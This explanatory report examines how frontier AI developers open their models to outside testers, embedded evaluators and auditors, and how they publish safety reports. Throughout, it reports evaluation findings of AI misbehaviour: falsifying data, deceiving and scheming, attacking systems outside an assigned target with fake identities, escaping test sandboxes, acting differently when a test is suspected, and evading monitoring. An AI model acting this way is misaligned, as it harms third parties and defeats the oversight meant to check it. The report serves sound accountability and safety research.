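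In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test, so it may behave differently outside one. Given this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

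SecureBio tested the safeguards on both dangerous and harmless requests. Astra with safeguards refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66% for Sol. It also answered fewer harmless biology requests, 95% instead of 99%. OpenAI's own biology tests showed a smaller drop, from 98.9% to 97.8%.

Anthropic's outside testers have had less time than the longest period OpenAI gave testers for GPT-5. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The decision worried people in the institute and elsewhere in the British government. METR did test for that release, and Anthropic reports that METR's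 findings on automated AI research were consistent with its own.

Some rivals have reported giving testers more time. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google DeepMind said it had given testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro three to five weeks, and xAI said it had given testers of Grok 4 more than five weeks. Neither company named its testers, so outsiders can't ask them what they found. Google's own staff also rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4.

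### Government institutes and private testers

Sunak announced the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 under a slightly different name. Its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models alongside private groups.

| Tester | Who pays | Examples of what it has tested | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | An early Claude Sonnet 4.5; OpenAI's biological safeguards, with non-public testing tools; Astra, including its reasoning | No |
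| CAISI | US government | GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and safeguards | No |
| METR | Donors; developers supply free access | GPT-5.6 Sol with and without guardrails, including its reasoning | No |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI offers all its testers payment | An early Claude Sonnet 4.5; a near-final Astra | No |

METR takes no money from developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI offers every outside assessor money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a paid tester may still hope to be invited to test the next model.

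The government institutes need the developers' permission to test their models, though not their money. Anthropic could turn the British institute away in September because the arrangement was voluntary. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's summer index. CAISI is part of that department, but the order relied on export controls, not on any right of CAISI to block a launch.

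### What testing takes in time, staff and money

Press reports in 2024 and 2025 suggested that OpenAI was allowing far too little time for safety tests. In 2024 a whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a week, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting days for evaluations that had previously taken months. Testers had two to three weeks with GPT-5 later that year, but Apollo had only three days with Astra, although by then it could read the model's reasoning. Outsiders now see more of OpenAI's models than they did in 2024, but some still get very little time.

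Longer tests also take more of the developer's time. Charnock and colleagues note that company staff must set up secure access, supervise the testers and negotiate terms, and that the people who know how may be busy. They suggest having a single liaison officer and standard agreements. When the UK institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, the two met about once a week, and OpenAI prepared special configurations for the testers to attack.

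Twenty working days of testing need not delay a launch if they run alongside other preparations. But if the developer keeps changing the model during those weeks, the testers may report on a different version from the one customers get. To avoid that, the company has to freeze the model early or delay the release until the testers finish.

OpenAI doesn't publish the fees it pays for a test or its own staff costs, so Wilson's estimate of $235,000 is one of the few public numbers. Computing can cost more than that. For Astra, one part of OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, excluding the attacking AI models. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, those hours would cost $400,000.

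Most outside groups lack the equipment for work on that scale. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it did its own tests of how dangerous an attacker could make the model with further training. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks.

Deep access has also led to accidents. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber tests that outsiders ran with reduced safeguards. The UK institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test more realistic, but the security firm Irregular had meant its tests to be isolated. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 of its own cyber test runs, in which Claude models got into the live systems of three organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the company attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding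 with Irregular that left test systems connected to the internet. The rate was low, but the organisations affected had not agreed to take part.

### What outside findings have changed

The quickest documented repair involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, describes a demonstration attack that combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses specific to AI and worked about half the time. OpenAI changed its safeguards to fix the flaws within one business day of the testers' report. Its staff had evidently not already found them. They might have done so later, since they had at least as much access as the testers, but it required people who knew both kinds of weakness.

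The UK institute's work on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 is harder to judge, because the institute's inside access helped it find failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to reproduce. That access made the tests more thorough, but some of the failures might never have led to harm.

In April 2026, the UK institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden requests, in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards and released the model to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. OpenAI said that other outside testers had confirmed it.

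OpenAI's own tests had apparently missed the weakness, or at least had not led to a fix by the time the institute looked, so the institute's finding probably changed a safeguard. There is no sign that it changed the launch, and the lack of a proper retest suggests that OpenAI put its schedule ahead of checking the fix.

For gpt-oss, outside reviewers persuaded OpenAI to change how it ran its worst-case training experiments. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others, which is unusually open. The advice improved the evidence behind the release, but OpenAI doesn't say the advice changed the model or the terms for downloading it.

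In 2025, the outside tester Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice in the system card that May and released a later version of the model. The advice may not have changed the launch. Anthropic said its own tests of similar early versions had shown much the same behaviour, so it had probably already found the problem, and developers routinely keep training a model after an early checkpoint.

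Outside test results often match the developer's own. Anthropic reports that METR's findings on automated AI research matched its own for Mythos 5 in June 2026 and again for the September models. Such agreement gives outsiders some reason to believe the company, but it doesn't change any decision. The largest restrictions on a launch don't necessarily start with an outside tester either. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, citing the large increase in the model's capabilities.

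The testing of Astra is the best recent example of outsiders finding something that a developer's own test had missed. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI then built a test that tempted Astra to attack a system outside its assigned target, and Astra never did. The UK institute built a different simulation, in which an agent stuck on a hacking exercise seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some of these attacks it used fake identities and offered malicious code to open-source projects. When the instructions ruled the internet out, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

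OpenAI published these results and released Astra anyway. It added a system that monitors for such behaviour and can interrupt it, but says the system came from its experience of using Astra internally. The institute was unsure how much to conclude from the attacks, because Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated and might behave differently with real targets. Even so, the system card would have been more reassuring if it had included only OpenAI's own test.

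OpenAI's own tests of Astra's hacking ability produced a more alarming result than Irregular's. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents, and in 29 hours it broke into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Breaking into the official version took another 12 hours. Astra also built a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular and OpenAI may not mean exactly the same thing by "hardened", but a company relying on Irregular's result alone could have placed Astra below the Critical threshold and therefore required weaker safeguards.

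## Auditors and evaluators working inside the companies

An audit is an outside check of whether a company's controls exist and work. In principle, it can show whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from its monitoring system, and how well the company controls models that only its own staff use. A test of a finished model can't show either, however long it lasts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders in to do parts of such an audit.

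### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, since a model can do harm even if it is never sold. The risks covered would be deliberate misuse, models that misbehave on their own, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

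To test a filter meant to block questions about pathogens, a tester sends it hostile requests and counts the failures. An auditor would also want to know who can switch the filter off, whether anyone did so last month, and whether a manager approved it. The answers are in access logs and meeting records, or known to employees. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for staff interviews and governance records, as well as access to the model's internals, its training and the company's allocation of computing power. To limit leaks, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

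Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, and Brundage and colleagues grade them on four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | What the auditor can judge | What the company has to provide | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of one system | Access to that system, and information the auditor largely takes on trust | Yes, as the best current practice |
| 2 | Risk across the company as a whole | More non-public information, so that the auditor relies less on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
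| 3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Deeper access still | No |
| 4 | Whether the company is deceiving the auditor about anything important | Enough access to rule such deception out | No |

Even a good audit at level 2, then, could not exclude the possibility that the company had misled its auditor.

Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties to the company and use standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, a non-profit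 that evaluates AI systems. They know what access the work requires, but their employers would also benefit if audits became normal.

### METR's team at Anthropic

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, later each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. Both researchers had an escort on site and worked on devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

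The researchers found ways for AI agents to evade OpenAI's monitoring and security restrictions. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes. If OpenAI is right, a three-week visit by two people led it to change a safeguard. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the visit, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any removals.

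The terms at Anthropic are considerably better for the evaluators. Amodei promised on 12 September that embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. The two sides then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* carries a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits. Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in them. The publicity may have helped.

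Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

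The architecture exception could matter a lot, because a model's design can affect how easily anyone can follow its reasoning. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, but that it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six evaluators are doing, a restriction meant to limit leaks further.

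Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluators, and METR is alone in the top one. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's periodic account of the danger from its models. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR, including Accenture, are at an early stage and come with more limited access and publication rights. For now, the Accenture programme, which has a billion-dollar budget, therefore gives outsiders less freedom than the METR programme, which involves six people from the charity.

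### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, Sam Altman also promised evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but concludes that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can question intermediate versions of the models and see the rewards they received in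 training.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a much broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first duty Amodei had listed for embedded evaluators.

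OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

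Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a practical problem for an audit because an employee who suspects that a safeguard doesn't work is probably the most useful person for an assessor to meet and the least likely to want the company to know about the meeting.

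Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why those talks were happening at all. The three have a grievance because OpenAI fired them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, but the terms Apollo itself published support their reading. Mowshowitz adds that the firings may discourage the remaining staff from speaking freely.

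OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as calling the agreements a first phase. OpenAI also plans to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027 and to share information on how test results inform its decisions to release models. Of the planned assessments, this one bears most directly on whether testing changes decisions.

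| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | Selected claims, models and training runs |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions; Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may publicly dispute the cuts | For Apollo, confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but nothing merely because it is unfavourable |
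| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | The same for METR; no reported terms for the others |
| Length and ending | Ongoing, with no reported minimum term or notice period | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |

METR's position at Anthropic resembles level 2 on the scale Brundage and colleagues propose, because it covers the company's practices and relies less on what the company chooses to tell outsiders. OpenAI's agreements are closer to level 1, though they give unusually deep access to a few narrow subjects.

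Neither company is reported to have given evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release. Evaluators can publish, but they can stay only as long as the company lets them. OpenAI can end their access by letting its agreements expire, while Anthropic would have to send METR away publicly, a few months after presenting METR's presence as the first step in a plan to make AI development safer.

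### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

On 20 October METR published a review of the section on catastrophic risk from models with the wrong goals in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic rated that risk as low. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」*, a Japanese news report, the rating covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and was one step up from February's "very low".

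Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do serious harm unnoticed. Later claims are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from less extreme misalignment. If the claims are sound, each protects against a mistake in the others.

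Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

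The reviewers reached this view with less access than METR now has. Anthropic had engaged them before the October arrangement, and they worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, in what they describe as a relatively lightweight review. But that version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

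METR's agreement may not last, because a more capable model would remove the main reason for it. Such models seem to be arriving faster. On 5 November METR published a separate investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

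Redaction also limited what readers could learn from that investigation. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, particularly for anyone who wants AI to progress more slowly, but the cuts still leave the public relying on METR's word where it used to rely on Anthropic's.

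There is little sign that Anthropic changed anything because of the October review. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and method after feedback and kept its conclusions. Five days before publication, Anthropic decided to give METR fuller access, as it had promised in September. The review probably didn't cause that decision, although the company may have seen a draft by then. In November McCandlish promised new steps to strengthen safety and security, but he linked them to the speed of AI progress.

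METR's earlier reviews had a clearer effect, though on Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) reviewed a February version of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version in March, and expected the company to update the public text to match. In May, METR expected similar revisions to Anthropic's account of the risks from automated AI research. For that review, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Neither review is known to have changed training, release or safeguards.

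### The White House accord

The US government took up the idea of outside auditors on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use;
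2. an internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord contained no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The companies have set no deadline for auditors to finish any work.

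The accord includes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, what methods to use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company could meet the December deadline by paying a firm of its choice to examine one minor control and keeping the findings private.

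OpenAI has already cited its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they are enough. If they are, a company can satisfy the third layer without any outsider checking its controls as a whole.

Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before it signed the accord, so signing probably changed little at the company. A wide-ranging first audit at Meta or Nvidia would be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

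### Supporters, critics and the problem of enforcement

Supporters of these arrangements point out that outsiders had seen very little of this before. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that companies rarely open themselves voluntarily to this kind of oversight. He hopes other developers will do the same and thinks a model that escapes control is a risk to business as well as to the public.

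The National Law Review argues for the accord on the legal ground that a duty to have working controls and let outsiders test them may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

A voluntary promise may also already have some legal force. American consumer protection law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long used it against companies that broke their published privacy promises. In principle, the commission could bring a similar case against a developer that announced an independent audit and never had one done, or that exaggerated what its auditor could see. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the government task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies, so he almost certainly knows what they promised.

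The accord's wording would make such a case difficult to win. To show deception, the commission would need a definite claim that turned out to be false, and "independent" has no agreed meaning here. This kind of enforcement also puts the companies that promise most at the most risk, so a developer could reduce its risk by promising less, or avoid it by promising nothing. The more specific terms that Anthropic and Apollo have published would be easier to enforce than anything in the accord.

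Other critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR were bound by the rules for accountants, it would probably have to decline the job. The companies also choose their own evaluators, an arrangement with a poor record in other industries.

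METR's conduct partly answers this concern, because METR published a harsh judgement of Anthropic's Risk Report when Anthropic could have blocked it. People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have often worked with the people who build them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A rule strict enough to meet Gyges's standard might leave very few qualified auditors.

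Gyges's objection about METR's authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR's only power is to publish, and Gyges says Anthropic could revoke the arrangement at any time.

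Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people are too few to audit a frontier developer. They have access to everything a risk team sees, so they would spend most of their time trying to keep up, and some material would go unread. He would still rather have the six than have none, and suggests judging Anthropic by whether their number grows as its models become more capable.

That may depend less on Anthropic than on how many suitable people there are. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and money does not seem to be the main obstacle. METR already has staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the accord, six companies need an outside auditor by the end of December, and because there is no standard for who qualifies, some may hire whoever is available.

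## Published safety reports and the scorecards built on them

Because qualified auditors are scarce, most people have to judge a model's safety from the reports its developer publishes. Researchers and campaigners also use these reports to score companies against one another. Writing a report takes staff time, but it usually costs much less than holding back a finished model, so a developer can keep publishing reports under competitive pressure. It is less obvious that reports affect what the company does with the model.

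### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos, which blocks fewer requests about biology and hacking, is for vetted users. The card has chapters on catastrophic risks, hacking, harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intended), its welfare and its general capabilities. The alignment chapter is the longest, at nearly 50 pages. The capabilities chapter takes up another 40 and reports benchmark scores, which a company would want to publish anyway.

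Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside testers contributed some results, and the company says their input also informs its launch decisions. But the card comes out with the model, so other readers can't object until customers are already using the model.

Turning test results into a conclusion takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Biology experts who tried planning an attack with it gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a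 knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it zero.

Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Fable 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold, and treated it as if it had. It ruled out the higher threshold because the model produced few original ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. Fable 5.1 then went on sale with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so the tests supported an existing decision without changing it.

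The card also includes unflattering findings. During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for the test, to read files outside it. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A company interested only in advertising would probably have left these findings out, though readers cannot tell whether the company omitted others.

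The next card, in November, reported better test behaviour from Mythos 5.2 but also gave a reason to doubt the improvement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was in a test, which Anthropic concedes makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic included the UK AI Security Institute among the outside testers this time, after leaving it out in September.

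Detailed cards let outsiders dispute a company's conclusions. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, which it defines partly as a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz rejects that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* because, a few days earlier, METR's investigation of a different internal model had put the speed-up at close to double. He considers the two models reasonably close in ability. He accepts the company's verdict on biology, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.2 when he wrote.

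### What a Risk Report adds

A system card describes one model at the time of its release. It contains little about models the company keeps internal or safeguards that have failed since the last launch. Anthropic intends its Risk Reports to fill these gaps.

| | System card | Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The one on release | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks |
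| Timing | With each release | Every three to six months |
| Safeguards | Those on the new model | How all the safeguards work together, and what has changed since the last report |
| Conclusion | Whether the model alters the latest overall assessment | The overall level of risk, and whether the benefits justify it |

Anthropic (2025) tried the idea with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It finalised the pilot in October 2025, five months after releasing the model. Regular reports began in February 2026. Between regular reports, the company can publish an update on a single model, as it did that April with its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

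Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of its safety framework, the company's own experts draft the reports and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about the models. The board normally hears of their decision afterwards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

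At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so a fairly large group could notice if the public version is misleading.

Anthropic also has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. In their GovAI commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that no other frontier developer sets out its reasons for going ahead in a structured way. In its first report, in February, Anthropic based part of its case on the benefits of its being a frontier AI company at all. That argument could support almost any release, because it doesn't depend on the particular model.

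The August report revealed more. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) highlighted Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. The company admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in ability. Models that are never sold don't get system cards, so without the Risk Report the public might not have known that Model 2 existed. Anthropic also described how it reviews models before its own staff use them.

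Anthropic also disclosed a serious lapse: its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in conversations between its models and contractors. The gap covered 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had introduced filters of this kind in May 2025, so the gap must have included February 2026, when it published its first Risk Report. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger. But anyone who assumed from the February report that the filters covered all of Anthropic's traffic was mistaken.

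Mowshowitz had expected little from these reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says the 186-page August document contains a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He says this reassures him only if the company isn't quietly leaving out the worst of it.

A detailed report can still be poorly argued. METR found that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Williams and Freund also like the reports but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

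### The Gemini 3 Deep Think case

A thorough safety report is of little use if it covers a different model from the one people are using. Critics said that for a week in February 2026, Google's published report did not cover the model the public was using.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page refers readers to safety reports for full test results and to model cards, Google's equivalent of system cards, for summaries. In August 2025, Google published a separate card for an earlier version of Deep Think, a setting in which Gemini does extra work on hard problems (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025). Google did not give the next generation of Deep Think its own card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), from November, presents it as an optional mode of Gemini 3 Pro.

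Google DeepMind published the full safety results for that model the same month in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google's framework at the time covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and, more tentatively, misalignment.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the AI companies, asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model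 applied. Pressed further, Google said that it had carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which calls it the next iteration in the series. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

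That inference is reasonable, but it depends on the timing. The jump in scores alone doesn't prove that Google had switched models, because one score is for Deep Think and the other is for Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary mode, and models often do much better when they have longer to think.

Google's first answer is still unconvincing, because the promise in its framework depends on how well an update performs, not on which model it is built on. An increase from 31% to 85% looks material by almost any standard. The second answer is better. If Google did run the extra evaluations before launch, it may well have kept its promise to test. But it didn't report the results, so users couldn't find out what the new tests had measured or how close the updated version had come to any of Google's thresholds. Publishing a page or two of results on launch day would have taken the company little work.

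### Does writing a report change decisions?

The most direct evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It then wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed these protections met its own standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, recalls that the writers had to collect information from many parts of the company, and that having it all in one place gave them a much better idea of where the safeguards were weakest.

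He also says that after publication, when staff considered exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, people often objected that "we'll have to explain why in our next update". He likes this because it discourages changes that would increase risk but still lets the company make them when it has a good reason. Anthropic's framework now formalizes this pressure. Once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or report any noteworthy departure.

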